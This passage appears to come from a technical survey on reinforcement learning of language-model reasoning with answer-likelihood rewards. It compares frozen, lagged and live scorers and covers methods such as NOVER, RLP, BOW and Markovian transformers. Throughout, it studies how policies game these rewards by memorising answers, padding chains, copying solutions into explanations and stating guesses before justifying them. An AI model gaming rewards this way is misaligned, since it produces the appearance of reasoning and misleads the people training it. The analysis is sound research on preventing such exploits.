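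Scoring with a frozen copy of the initial policy avoided the collapse, but the policy learned nothing useful from the copy's scores. The rows of the table differ in training length and other settings, so the gap between 55.1% and 73.83% does not measure the benefit of freezing. The three runs at step 200 are easier to compare because they used the same source of checklists. Larger verifiers raised accuracy by 8.5 and 10.1 points from its starting value, which suggests that the frozen copy failed mainly because it judged poorly.

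A frozen copy may do better as a likelihood scorer than it did as a checklist verifier, because a likelihood scorer receives the reference answer and so has an easier task. A live likelihood scorer should also be less prone to collapse, since it cannot gain by giving more probability to a wrong answer, but it can still learn to give the reference answer high probability after any chain.

### How a lagged copy follows the policy

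The usual lagged scorer is an exponential moving average. If *θ* stands for the policy's weights and *φ* for the copy's, each update changes the copy as follows:

$$\phi \leftarrow \tau\phi + (1 - \tau)\theta$$

The *decay* τ is a number just below 1. With τ = 0.99, each update sets the copy's weights to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the policy's. After *n* updates, the copy's original weights have a share of $\tau^n$, which halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln \tau$ updates.

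The delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose the policy moves a distance *v* in the same direction at every update, and the copy trails it by *d*. The policy's next move widens the gap to *d* + *v*, and the averaging then shrinks it by a factor of τ. The gap stops changing when

$$d = \tau(d + v), \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}\,v$$

For τ = 0.99, the copy ends up 99 updates behind.

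| Averaging rule | Half-life of old weights, in updates | Delay under steady drift, in updates | Share of starting weights after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay 0.99, every update | 69 | 99 | 0.004% |
| Decay 0.999, every update | 693 | 999 | 37% |
| Decay 0.9995, every update | 1,386 | 1,999 | 61% |
| Decay 0.9, every 100th update | about 700 | 900 to 1,000 | 35% |

Periodic copying is simpler. The copy stays fixed for a set number of updates and is then updated to the policy's current weights, so its delay grows from zero to the full interval and then resets.

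Averaging also smooths out random changes. If the policy's weights fluctuate independently around a steady value at each update, the copy's weights have $(1-\tau)/(1+\tau)$ times the variance. With τ = 0.99, their standard deviation is about 7% of the policy's. This reduces drift that has no particular direction, but it doesn't cancel drift towards a memorised answer.

The next table shows such drift. The sound chain's score stays at −0.22 nats, while memorisation raises the filler's score under the policy from −1.61 to −0.61 nats over the first 1,000 updates. Memorisation then stops. The calculation assumes that scores change in proportion to weights, which is only roughly true.

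| Scorer | Sound chain's lead at the start | After 1,000 updates | After 2,000 | After 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Lagged, decay 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Lagged, decay 0.999 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Frozen | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The slower copy keeps most of the lead for the first 1,000 updates, then loses it. The delay is still useful if the policy learns to write sound chains during that time, because it no longer earns rewards for filler it has stopped writing.

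The delay needed depends on how often each question comes up. With 7,000 questions and 64 per update, a question returns about every 109 updates. By then, a copy with decay 0.99 has absorbed 67% of what the policy learned from the question last time, so it offers little protection against memorisation. A copy with decay 0.999 has absorbed only 10%, but after ten passes through the data it will have absorbed 67% of what the policy learned in the first pass.

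Lagged copies come from deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The network's training target includes its own estimate for the next situation, so every update also moves the target. Engineers therefore compute the target with a *target network*, an older copy that they replace at intervals or update as a moving average. This makes training steadier without changing the solutions, because the copy catches up once the main network stops changing. Lagged scorers have the same effect, so lagged scoring could still settle on any policy that detached self-scoring could, including one that has memorised the answers.

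A lagged copy doesn't correct a target that was wrong from the start either. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) describes Co-Rewarding, a method without reference answers. A moving-average copy of the policy answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the target. In the earlier majority-voting example, the policy answers 68 on 60% of its attempts, but the correct answer is 72. The copy starts with the same majority answer, so it would normally reward 68 from the first update. The delay only matters if the policy's majority answer later changes.

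### A lagged scorer in practice

*NOVER* (2025) is the clearest example of answer-likelihood scoring with a lagged copy. It trains models on ordinary question-and-answer data with no program or model to check the answers. The policy and a proxy model start with identical weights, and the proxy computes the likelihood of the reference answer after each complete chain. Every 100 updates, the proxy's weights become a mix of 90% their old values and 10% the policy's (last row of the delay table). After 5,000 updates, the maximum in the main experiments, the starting weights would make up 0.5% of the mix.

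Training changes only a small adapter, an add-on with about 0.4% of the model's parameters. The proxy uses the same base model with its own adapter, so it takes little extra memory. Computing the rewards takes about 5% of the training time.

The developers tested Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on seven datasets, including science questions, social reasoning, story writing and translation. Average accuracy rose from 28.2% to 39.4% for the smaller model and from 31.1% to 47.3% for the larger one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 30.5% for the smaller model and 38.9% for the larger one. A lagged scorer can therefore train a useful policy, but these results do not show that the lag caused the improvement.

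The ablation of synchronisation comes closer to that question. It tracked the length of the responses during training.

- With only the likelihood and format rewards, and no synchronisation, some runs produced long, garbled output and others shrank to almost no reasoning, such as a single keyword naming the subject of the problem.
- Synchronising the proxy made these failures much less common, although the garbled output still appeared occasionally.
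- A run with an extra reward for shorter and better chains, and no reward at all for badly formatted output, recovered from failures but kept having them.
- The complete method was stable, and the developers say that it can train for more than 200,000 steps without either failure.

*NOVER* attributes the failures to a growing mismatch between the proxy and the policy, but reports no accuracy figures for these runs. The ablation supports scoring with a lagged copy over a frozen one. No run used the current policy as the scorer, so the ablation does not show whether a lagged copy works better than the current policy.

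The scoring formula is another possible cause of the garbled output. The method ranks chains by the perplexity of the reference answer, but it first divides the answer's negative log-likelihood per token by $1 + \ln|t|$, where |*t*| is the length of the chain. If the answer's log-likelihood is −1.0 nats per token, the adjusted perplexity is 1.35 after a 10-token chain and 1.13 after a 1,000-token chain. Lower is better, so the longer chain ranks higher even though the answer is no more probable after it. The two chains would tie if the answer's log-likelihood after the longer one fell to −2.39 nats per token. The formula rewards padding whichever copy of the model computes the likelihood, so an outdated proxy may not be the cause of some of the long output.

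### A lagged baseline with a live scorer

*RLP* also keeps a moving-average copy of the model, with a decay of 0.999, but uses it only for the baseline without reasoning. The current policy scores the reasoning. The developers say they chose a lagged baseline to reduce reward hacking. They argue that the policy would drift too far from a frozen baseline, and that using the current policy as the baseline would make the reward collapse towards zero.

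The update formula does not support this reasoning. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each chain's reward, and all the chains in a group have the same baseline, so the baseline cancels. *NOVER* proves a similar result for its perplexity scores and leaves out the baseline for that reason.

Training should therefore be the same for every decay, apart from random variation. *RLP* tested four values on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

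| Decay | Average accuracy on mathematics | Average accuracy on science |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.96% | 32.11% |
| 0.99 | 45.20% | 36.31% |
| 0.995 | 45.18% | 37.36% |
| 0.999 | 45.98% | 37.38% |
| 0.9995 | 45.64% | 36.84% |

The trained models differ by at most 0.8 points in mathematics and 1.1 in science, which is more likely noise between runs than the clear peak at 0.999 that the developers see. The published update gives no reason for any difference, and the test included neither a frozen nor a live baseline.

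The part of the reward that distinguishes the chains comes from the live policy, so *RLP* is a case of self-scoring. Its results also give a rough idea of how much a live scorer can change during training. The updates act only on the reasoning tokens, yet perplexity on a set of Wikipedia text fell from 5.83 for the original model to 4.48 for the trained model, an improvement of 0.27 nats per token. It is unclear from the paper whether supervised post-training came before this measurement, so the reasoning updates may not account for all of the improvement.

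Mixing two copies would be riskier for step gains. If the live policy computed the score after each step and a lagged copy computed the score before it, the intermediate scores would no longer cancel in the sum. For example, if the live policy scores the reference answer 0.1 nats higher than the lagged copy does after the same text, every step earns an extra 0.1 nats, even an empty one, and a 20-step chain gains 2 nats from its length alone. The policy could then raise its reward by splitting its reasoning into smaller steps. *RLP* avoids this problem because each chain gets a single reward. For step gains, the same copy should compute both scores.

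### Choosing between the copies

*When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) comes close to making the missing comparison. It tests several schedules for updating the teacher in self-distillation, on science questions and tool use. But its reward is a check for the correct answer or tool call, and it evaluates each schedule only once, at step 100, which is too early to learn much about slow drift.

The related experiments give mixed evidence. Refreshing the copy worked better than freezing it in distillation and in the self-certainty runs, and *NOVER*'s chain lengths weakly suggest the same. The live checklist verifier collapsed, which is evidence for using an older copy, or at least for adding safeguards. None of these experiments used step gains, so any ranking of these options for step gains is an inference.

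For a short run, a frozen copy looks safest because the policy has little time to move away from it or find its errors. For a long run that repeats the same questions many times, a slowly lagged copy seems better, with a delay of several passes through the data. A live scorer makes most sense when the dataset is so large that questions rarely repeat, since memorised answers then matter less. If the main problem is that the policy guesses early, the choice of copy should matter little, because all three score a chain highly when it states the right answer.

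## Does scoring with a different model help?

Live, lagged and frozen copies of the policy all descend from the same pretrained model, so they tend to share its mistakes. A separate scorer, such as a model from another family, should make different mistakes. In the closest published test, though, a policy trained with a frozen copy of itself did at least as well as one trained with a scorer from another family. Another option is to hide the question from the scorer, so it has to find the answer in the reasoning. This makes it harder to earn reward with empty text, but the policy can still write a guess in its reasoning.

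### What another model's scores change

A separate scorer with fixed weights has the same advantages as a frozen copy, but its weaknesses differ from the policy's. The strange chain in the previous section raised the frozen copy's answer probability to 0.97, although the policy rarely answered correctly after it. A chain like that is less likely to raise the answer probability of a model with a different training history. A separate scorer may also not have memorised the same answers as the policy in pretraining, although model families train on much of the same public text, including well-known competition problems.

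The drawback is that the score now estimates how often another model would succeed after reading the policy's reasoning. If that model is much weaker or much stronger than the policy, its step gains may be of little use. The table shows invented scores for one sound three-step chain.

| Scorer | Answer probability at the start and after each step | Step gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as able as the policy | 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 | 2.77 |
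| Barely able to follow the steps | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.75 | 0, 0.41, 3.22 | 3.62 |
| Able to solve the question alone | 0.90, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05 |

The weak scorer gives nearly all the credit to the step that states the answer. The strong scorer already assigns the answer a high probability from the question alone, so no chain could gain more than 0.11 nats. Group normalisation would enlarge any small differences that remained. A scorer that suits the policy at the start may also become too weak as the policy improves.

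A scorer's ability can matter more than its independence when the judgement is difficult. In the checklist experiments of Dash and colleagues, the larger verifiers beat the frozen copy, but they differed from it in both size and origin, so the effect of independence cannot be separated from the effect of size.

### BOW: scoring the reasoning without the context

In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about the next word of a story, with the actual next word serving as the reference answer. They were concerned that existing rewards teach a model to defend whichever word it already prefers. In one example, Mary works in a hospital and interacts with patients and staff, and the text breaks off at "Mary is a". The model prefers "nurse", but "doctor" also fits. They wanted the policy to describe the range of plausible words without arguing for one.

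The policy reads the context and writes its reasoning. A frozen scorer then receives the reasoning, but not the context, and predicts the next word. The reward is the probability it gives to the first token of the actual next word:

$$r_{\text{core}}(\tau) = P_J(w^* \mid \tau)$$

Here *τ* is the reasoning, $w^*$ is that token and *J* is the scorer, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each chain gets one reward, with no separate scores for its steps.

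Two adjustments make the reward less sharp. A *temperature* of 5 raises every probability to the power 1/5 and rescales them to sum to one, so a token that was 32 times as probable as another becomes only twice as probable. The scorer also keeps only its 100 most probable tokens, and the reward is zero if the correct token is not among them.

The full method, BOW-Reg, adds a *breadth penalty*:

$$R(\tau) = r_{\text{core}}(\tau) - 0.1\,\lVert P_J(\cdot \mid \tau) - P_J(\cdot \mid C)\rVert_1$$

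*C* is the context, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the scorer, given the context, assigns 0.5 to "nurse", 0.3 to "doctor" and 0.2 to "surgeon". If the reasoning then raises the probability of "nurse" to 1, the differences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the penalty is 0.1. Reasoning that doesn't change the probabilities gets no penalty. BOW-Core is the version without this penalty.

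Shen and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on about 45,000 positions in narrative prose. They used GPT-4.1 mini to select positions where the next word required real inference. They made a single pass through the data, with five chains per context. The policies had little chance to memorise answers from repeated contexts, so the results cannot show whether a separate scorer protects against such memorisation.

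The scoring made each pass slower. On four H200 processors, one pass took about 6 hours with a reward for exactly matching the next word, 9 hours with BOW-Core and 12 hours with BOW-Reg, which needs a second scoring pass for the context.

### Why a perfect scorer should not see the question

An appendix to the BOW paper gives a theoretical reason for hiding the context from the scorer. The argument assumes an ideal scorer that receives both the context *C* and the reasoning *τ* and rewards the policy with the log-probability of the next word *Y*.

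1. The policy writes *τ* from *C* alone, without seeing *Y*. Once *C* is known, *τ* therefore contains no further information about *Y*.
2. An ideal scorer uses all the information in *C*, so adding *τ* does not change its prediction: $P(Y \mid C, \tau) = P(Y \mid C)$.
3. The reward is then $r = \log P(Y \mid C)$, which is the same for every chain the policy could write.
4. With a constant reward, the average update to the reasoning is zero:

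$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[r\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid C)\big] = r\,\nabla \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau \mid C) = r\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The first step also holds for mathematics, because the policy does not see the reference answer there either. Reasoning can still help a model by doing computation, even if it adds no information. For example, the question "What is 24 × 37?" already determines the answer, so an ideal scorer would immediately assign 888 a probability of 1, but a real model often needs to see the intermediate products.

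The second step is therefore the weak one. Real scorers are far from ideal, and the BOW experiments include evidence of this. One baseline, a simplified version of *RLP*, scored with a frozen copy of the initial policy, which received both the context and the reasoning. Its reward was the log-probability of the next word with the reasoning minus the log-probability without it. This training raised the Qwen policy's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, from 64.48% to 68.43%, and lowered its score on a test of ambiguous references from 36.12% to 15.42%. If the signal had vanished, the training would have changed the policy very little.

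The theorem is more useful as a description of a trend. The closer a scorer comes to solving the question without the reasoning, the less the reasoning can change its score, as in the last row of the first table. A strong separate scorer may therefore give a weaker signal than a less capable one, unless the training program hides the question from it.

However, hiding the context from the scorer does not guarantee that the policy will reason. If the policy copies the whole context into its chain, an ideal scorer can again predict the next word as well as possible, whatever else the chain contains. The BOW prompt asks for self-contained text, and the sample chains begin by quoting the sentence they are meant to continue. Shen and colleagues accept this limitation and claim only that information must pass through the reasoning to affect the core reward. In mathematics, a policy could similarly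 restate the problem and leave the scorer to solve it.

Another theorem in the appendix covers the case where the scorer receives only the reasoning. If the reward is a log-probability and the scorer is well calibrated, the best reasoning preserves as much information about the next word as possible. The experiments instead used a probability flattened by the temperature, which is neither a logarithm nor calibrated, so the theorem does not directly describe the trained models.

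### Results against the frozen baseline

The table compares BOW with the information-gain baseline that scores with a frozen copy and receives the context. The reasoning column averages ten benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and multi-step reasoning. SharedRef tests how models handle ambiguous references. HoWN-Simple asks for plain definitions of words with several meanings, and the last column gives the share of responses that define only one meaning.

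| Policy and reward | Reasoning average | SharedRef correct | One meaning only (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 69.7% | 36.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen, information gain | 69.6% | 15.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen, BOW-Core | 69.7% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen, BOW-Reg | 70.8% | 78.9% | 31.9% |
| Llama, before training | 67.1% | 14.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama, information gain | 66.9% | 15.9% | 28.2% |
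| Llama, BOW-Core | 68.2% | 21.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama, BOW-Reg | 67.4% | 29.1% | 7.4% |

On general reasoning, BOW beat the information-gain baseline by 0.1 to 1.3 points and was never more than 1.2 points above the untrained model. The paper reports no repeated runs, so these gaps may be noise. Shen and colleagues count a BOW variant as the best trained method in 17 of 20 comparisons, but BOW had two entries in each and every baseline had one. The other baselines did worse. The exact-match reward averaged 66.4% for Qwen and 61.5% for Llama. Two supervised methods lowered the Llama policy to about 35% because it often declined to answer or produced garbled text.

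The gains are much larger on the ambiguity tests, which are closer to what BOW trains. Most of the Qwen policy's improvement came with the breadth penalty, which suggests that hiding the context was not enough by itself.

For the Llama policy, the information-gain baseline and BOW used the same scorer, the frozen weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was also the policy's starting checkpoint. Differences between the two methods therefore come from other changes, such as hiding the context and using a flattened probability instead of a logarithm. BOW-Core's advantage in average reasoning accuracy was 1.3 points for the Llama policy and 0.1 for the Qwen policy, whose scorer came from another model family. On SharedRef, the advantage was larger for Qwen, at 35 points compared with 5 for Llama. The policies also started from very different scores, so this comparison can't isolate the effect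 of a scorer from another family.

### Swapping the scorer

A better comparison keeps the policy fixed and changes only the scorer. Shen and colleagues did this with the Qwen policy and BOW-Core when testing how much the method depends on its settings. One replacement scorer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the checkpoint the policy started from. The test can serve as a comparison of related and unrelated scorers, although they do not present it as one.

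| Change from the Llama 3.1 8B scorer | Average over ten benchmarks | WinoGrande | Average over the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own starting checkpoint (Qwen2.5 7B) | +0.87 | +6.32 | +0.27 |
| Smaller Llama scorer (1 billion parameters) | +0.27 | +4.03 | −0.15 |
| Temperature 2 and top 50 tokens, same scorer | +1.20 | +6.47 | +0.62 |

The frozen copy did slightly better than the Llama scorer, so this test provides no evidence that independence improves accuracy. The advantage is probably smaller than the average suggests. All three changes raised WinoGrande accuracy by at least four points despite having little in common, so the simplest explanation is that the original run happened to do badly on that benchmark. Without WinoGrande, the scorers are almost equal.

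It is more surprising that the policy trained about as well with a scorer that had an eighth of the parameters. Predicting the next word from a description may be easy enough for a small model. A mathematical derivation would probably be harder to score, and a weak scorer might recognise only the final answer.

The sharper reward gave the largest improvement, although Shen and colleagues had chosen their default scorer because its probabilities were less concentrated. In one example, Llama gave "water" a probability of 0.7575 as the next word, while Qwen gave it 0.9995. They ran the swaps only on general reasoning benchmarks and did not test whether the sharper scorers also led the policy to name its favourite word more often, which the flatter setting was meant to avoid.

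### Why the chains still named answers

Hiding the context did not produce neutral descriptions. During training with BOW-Core, Shen and colleagues sometimes saw chains that listed only a few candidate words, or that put the policy's top candidate in slightly longer prose. For a sentence about rolling something up before a thunderstorm, the sample BOW-Core chain lists several objects and then selects "window".

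A small calculation shows why the reward allows this. Suppose four words are plausible, and the policy's favourite is correct half the time. The scorer chooses among 100 tokens. If a chain names one word, the scorer rates that word 1,000 times as probable as any other token. If a chain lists all four, each listed word is 250 times as probable as any token outside the list. If a chain gives only a vague description, all 100 tokens are equally probable.

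| Chain | Average reward at temperature 1 | Average reward at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the favourite | 0.455 | 0.024 |
| Lists all four words | 0.228 | 0.028 |
| Vague description | 0.010 | 0.010 |

At temperature 1, naming the favourite scores highest. At temperature 5, the list scores slightly higher, and naming the favourite is worthwhile only when it is right more than 63% of the time, up from 25% at temperature 1. The flattening therefore does discourage weak guesses. But at either temperature, both kinds of chain that Shen and colleagues observed score higher than a vague description.

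A study with human annotators found the same tendency. Annotators compared anonymous chains from four versions of the Qwen policy on 150 contexts and could choose more than one in a tie. They chose BOW-Reg as best or tied for best at covering the plausible words in 83% of cases, compared with 52% for BOW-Core, 48% for the untrained model and 25% for the model trained with the exact-match reward. When they looked for the chain that best matched the word they expected, they chose BOW-Core most often (81%) and BOW-Reg least often (41%). BOW-Core had become better at conveying the likely word but covered the plausible words only slightly better than the untrained model.

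The breadth penalty does not transfer to questions with one correct answer, because it penalizes the policy for solving them. If a sound derivation raises the probability of 72 from 0.05 to 0.80, the probabilities of all other answers fall by a total of 0.75. The distance from the starting distribution is then at least 1.5, and the penalty at least 0.15. A correct guess would receive the same penalty, so the penalty would not separate guesses from derivations either.

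### Explanations scored by a student

A separate scorer can also reward copying. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a teacher model to write an explanation when given a question and its solution. A frozen student model receives the question and the explanation, and the training program measures the probability the student assigns to the solution. Other models later train on the explanations as examples of reasoning.

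The student and teacher are separate models, but both started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student had additional training on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Cetin and colleagues found that a different student gave similar reward values, but that student was also a Qwen model, so their experiments provide little evidence about scorers from another family.

The reward has two parts:

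$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - 3\,r^{\text{KL}}$$

The solution score $r^{\text{SS}}$ is the average log-probability of the solution's tokens under the student, plus 0.01 times the lowest of them. The naturalness penalty $r^{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions at each token of the explanation, plus 0.01 times the largest one. The teacher's prompt includes the solution, while the student is given only the question and the explanation so far, so the divergence is large at tokens that are predictable only with the solution.

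Cetin and colleagues trained one teacher without the naturalness penalty and another without the lowest and largest terms. They then trained a new 7-billion-parameter model on each teacher's explanations for about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. The last column averages scores on MATH-500, the AIME competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training data for the new model | MATH-500 | Average of three benchmarks |
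|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 39.2% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 82.0% | 46.6% |
| Teacher with the full reward | 82.8% | 49.5% |
| Teacher without the naturalness penalty | 63.8% | 34.1% |
| Teacher without the lowest and largest terms | 79.0% | 47.4% |

Without the naturalness penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution as its explanation, and models trained on its output did worse than with no extra training. Cetin and colleagues attribute this to pretrained models' tendency to repeat text in their context. This is one of the few published cases of a model learning a text exploit from an answer-likelihood reward. Scorer drift can't have caused it, because the scorer's weights were fixed. The exploit was unusually easy to find because the solution was in the teacher's prompt, and a policy that has to guess the answer would find it more slowly.

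Removing the lowest and largest terms, by contrast, made the explanations almost twice as long as the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning and filled them with repeated steps, because extra easy tokens reduce the average penalty from a few hard ones.

The combined reward did identify useful explanations. Before reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained one model on each rank. The correlation between rank and the trained model's performance was above 0.89. This supports the combined reward but does not show how well the solution score would have done alone.

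The naturalness penalty also depends on the length of the reference answer. Suppose a 100-token explanation reveals a one-token answer. The teacher writes that token with near certainty, while the student gave it a probability of 0.05, so the divergence at that token is 3.0 nats. Averaging over 100 tokens gives 0.03, the largest-value term adds 0.03, and multiplying the sum by 3 gives a penalty of 0.18. If revealing the token raises the answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.80, the solution score rises by about 2.8. The penalty discourages copying a long solution, because it applies to many tokens, but it would hardly discourage leaking a short answer.

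The second model added little computing overhead for Cetin and colleagues, who moved the student out of processor memory when they did not need it and spent more than 90% of the training time generating text. In the BOW experiments, where the chains were shorter, the scorer increased the time by 50%.

### Chains that must replace the question

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, hid the question during scoring without using a separate model. The policy reads the question and writes a chain of thought of limited length, then predicts the answer from that chain with the question removed. They call this *Markovian* because the prediction depends only on the chain, as the next state of a Markov process depends only on the current one.

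The scorer is the model being trained, and the update includes the answer term. The reward also subtracts a score from a frozen copy of the initial model, but this baseline cancels within each batch, as it does in *RLP*. The method is therefore self-scoring, but the scorer does not see the question. This prevents a memorised link from question to answer from raising the score directly, although the link could still affect the score if the chain restates the question.

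The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school word problems, ARC-Challenge and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, and the arithmetic task is to add 15 numbers.

| Task | Before training | Question visible to the scorer | Question hidden | Question hidden, score detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | 62.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
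| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | 46.6% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 40.7% |
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% | 62.0% |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, but nearly all of the drop came from MMLU and GSM8K. The differences on the other three tasks are within the reported uncertainty. Detaching the score raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.1 points and lowered arithmetic accuracy by 17. None of these columns uses a separate or frozen scorer.

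The arithmetic results are good evidence of real reasoning. The untrained model could almost never add the 15 numbers, and a sample chain from the trained model keeps a correct running total up to the final sum of 761. But the same training barely helped Qwen3 4B on arithmetic, where its accuracy rose from 0% to 0.5%, even though its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13.0% to 71.6%.

High accuracy on ARC-Challenge is weaker evidence, because its chains had at most 50 tokens and a chain that just stated the correct option would have been enough. Viteri and colleagues tried to show that the chains matter by damaging them, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell by 25 points more when the question was hidden than when it was visible. The extra loss averaged 5.3 points on GSM8K, and on arithmetic, accuracy fell slightly less when the question was hidden.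 Some extra loss is inevitable, because a model that still has the question can fall back on it. Deleting the option letter from a bare answer would also destroy the prediction, so this test can't distinguish a derivation from a stated answer.

They also gave the trained policy's GSM8K chains to three other models: Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. As the policy's own reward rose during training, the answers became more probable under the other models too. This is useful evidence for the live scorer, because the other models' scores would not have risen if training had only changed the policy's own probabilities or taught it a private code. But a chain that states "the answer is 108" would raise GPT-2's score too, so the test doesn't rule out text exploits that work on any model. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could work out the answer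 while reading the question and write a justification afterwards. They consider this unlikely because of the length limit and a penalty for moving away from the initial model's style.

### Step gains without the question

BOW, the teacher model and the Markovian method all give one reward to a complete text. If a method instead used step gains and hid the question, the starting score would have to be the answer's probability with no information, say 0.001 for the answer 72. A sound chain would probably begin by restating the problem.

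| Point in the chain | Answer probability | Step gain |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.001 | |
| After restating the problem | 0.05 | 3.91 |
| After step 1 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| After step 2 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| After step 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Restating the problem scores higher than all three reasoning steps together. A chain that opens with "The answer is 72" gets the same total, 6.68 nats, in its first step. A scorer from another model family would have the same problem, because both results follow from the scorer's input. Counting gains only after the restatement would avoid rewarding it. The remaining gains would match those of a scorer that sees the question, but a correct guess in the next step would still get the full 2.77 nats.

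## Which changes to the reward formula help?

A second scoring model takes memory, and tests with scorers from another model family showed no clear gain in accuracy. Most methods therefore keep the current policy as the scorer and change how its scores become a reward. They subtract a baseline, reward only new high scores, or add a separate reward for the final answer. Most reported gains are a few points and come from single runs, and some cannot come from the change that the developers credit.

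### Subtracting the score without reasoning

An easy question can have a high answer probability before any reasoning, so a raw score mixes the effect of the chain with the ease of the question. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues score the reference answer twice, once after the chain (*r*) and once directly after the question (*r′*). The reward is the difference, with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1:

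$$\hat r = \min\{1, \max\{0, r - r'\}\}$$

They also skip questions whose chains all earn similar rewards, because those questions are probably too easy or too hard. The threshold for skipping follows a moving average of the spread in rewards. Both scores are averages of token probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1 and only the floor can affect the reward.

One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions and then removed one component at a time. TheoremQA tests the use of theorems from mathematics and science, and Minerva is a set of mathematics problems.

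| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Raw score, without baseline or floor | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| No skipping of questions | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Likelihood of the whole answer instead of the token average | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Removing the baseline, *r′*, lowered scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points. But *r′* is the same for every chain in a group, so it is cancelled by the group normalisation in GRPO, which Yu and colleagues used for training. They note that GRPO makes dividing by the answer's length redundant, and the same argument applies to their baseline.

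The floor is different, because it changes chains unequally. The table follows four chains for a question with *r′* = 0.40.

| Chain | Score | Normalised | Score minus baseline | Normalised | With floor at 0 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.34 | 0.30 | 1.34 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.45 | −0.10 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.10 | −1.34 | −0.30 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.82 |

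Subtraction alone changes nothing. With the floor, chains C and D get equally low rewards, and the best chain gets more credit. The floor also reduces the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.22 to 0.12, so a threshold of 0.15 would skip this question only with the floor. The ablation removed the subtraction and the floor together, so it cannot separate their effects. The effect must come from the floor, from its influence on which questions training skips, or from variation between runs. On TheoremQA, 2.7 points is about 20 of the 747 questions.

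The floor may partly protect against memorisation. If the policy can already give the answer without reasoning, *r′* is high, so few chains score above it and the question stops contributing to training. This protection fails if the policy has learned to give the answer only after a chain, as in the memorisation example.

Performance fell most in the ablation when the reward used the likelihood of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Yu and colleagues compare an answer with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is five times larger for the second answer, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

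Averaging also gives credit for partly matching answers. Suppose the reference answer is 72, with "7" and "2" as separate tokens, and a chain concludes that the answer is 62. The scorer might give "7" a probability of 0.01 and then, after the forced "7", give "2" a probability of 0.95. The average is 0.48, although the whole answer has a probability below 0.01. Yu and colleagues consider partial credit an advantage because 199 is closer than 1 to a correct answer of 200, but matching digits are a poor measure of how close a chain came to solving the problem.

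### Rewarding only a new best score

The record-score rule of Wang, Wang and colleagues changes the step gain itself. If $h_k$ is the highest answer log-likelihood up to step *k*, starting from $h_0 = \ell_0$, each step earns $h_k - h_{k-1}$, and the total is the last record minus the first:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\ \ell_k - h_{k-1}) = \max_{0 \le j \le K} \ell_j - \ell_0$$

Inserting a detour whose scores never beat the record therefore leaves the total unchanged. The total also cannot exceed $-\ell_0$, which is 3.00 nats for a question with a starting probability of 0.05, however often the score falls and recovers.

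The rule still favours long chains slightly, because every step is another chance to beat the previous best score by luck. Suppose the steps make no progress and each score varies randomly around the starting score, with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. A five-step chain then receives a reward of about 0.23 nats on average, and a 20-step chain about 0.37. Plain step gains would average zero for both. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and rely on length limits, the required step format and the outcome reward to limit it.

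Their tests with 3-billion-parameter models also covered questions about images. Like the text results, each figure is an average over four benchmarks from a single run. Every trained version was also rewarded for correct formatting.

| Training reward | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Outcome reward | 63.9% | 54.2% |
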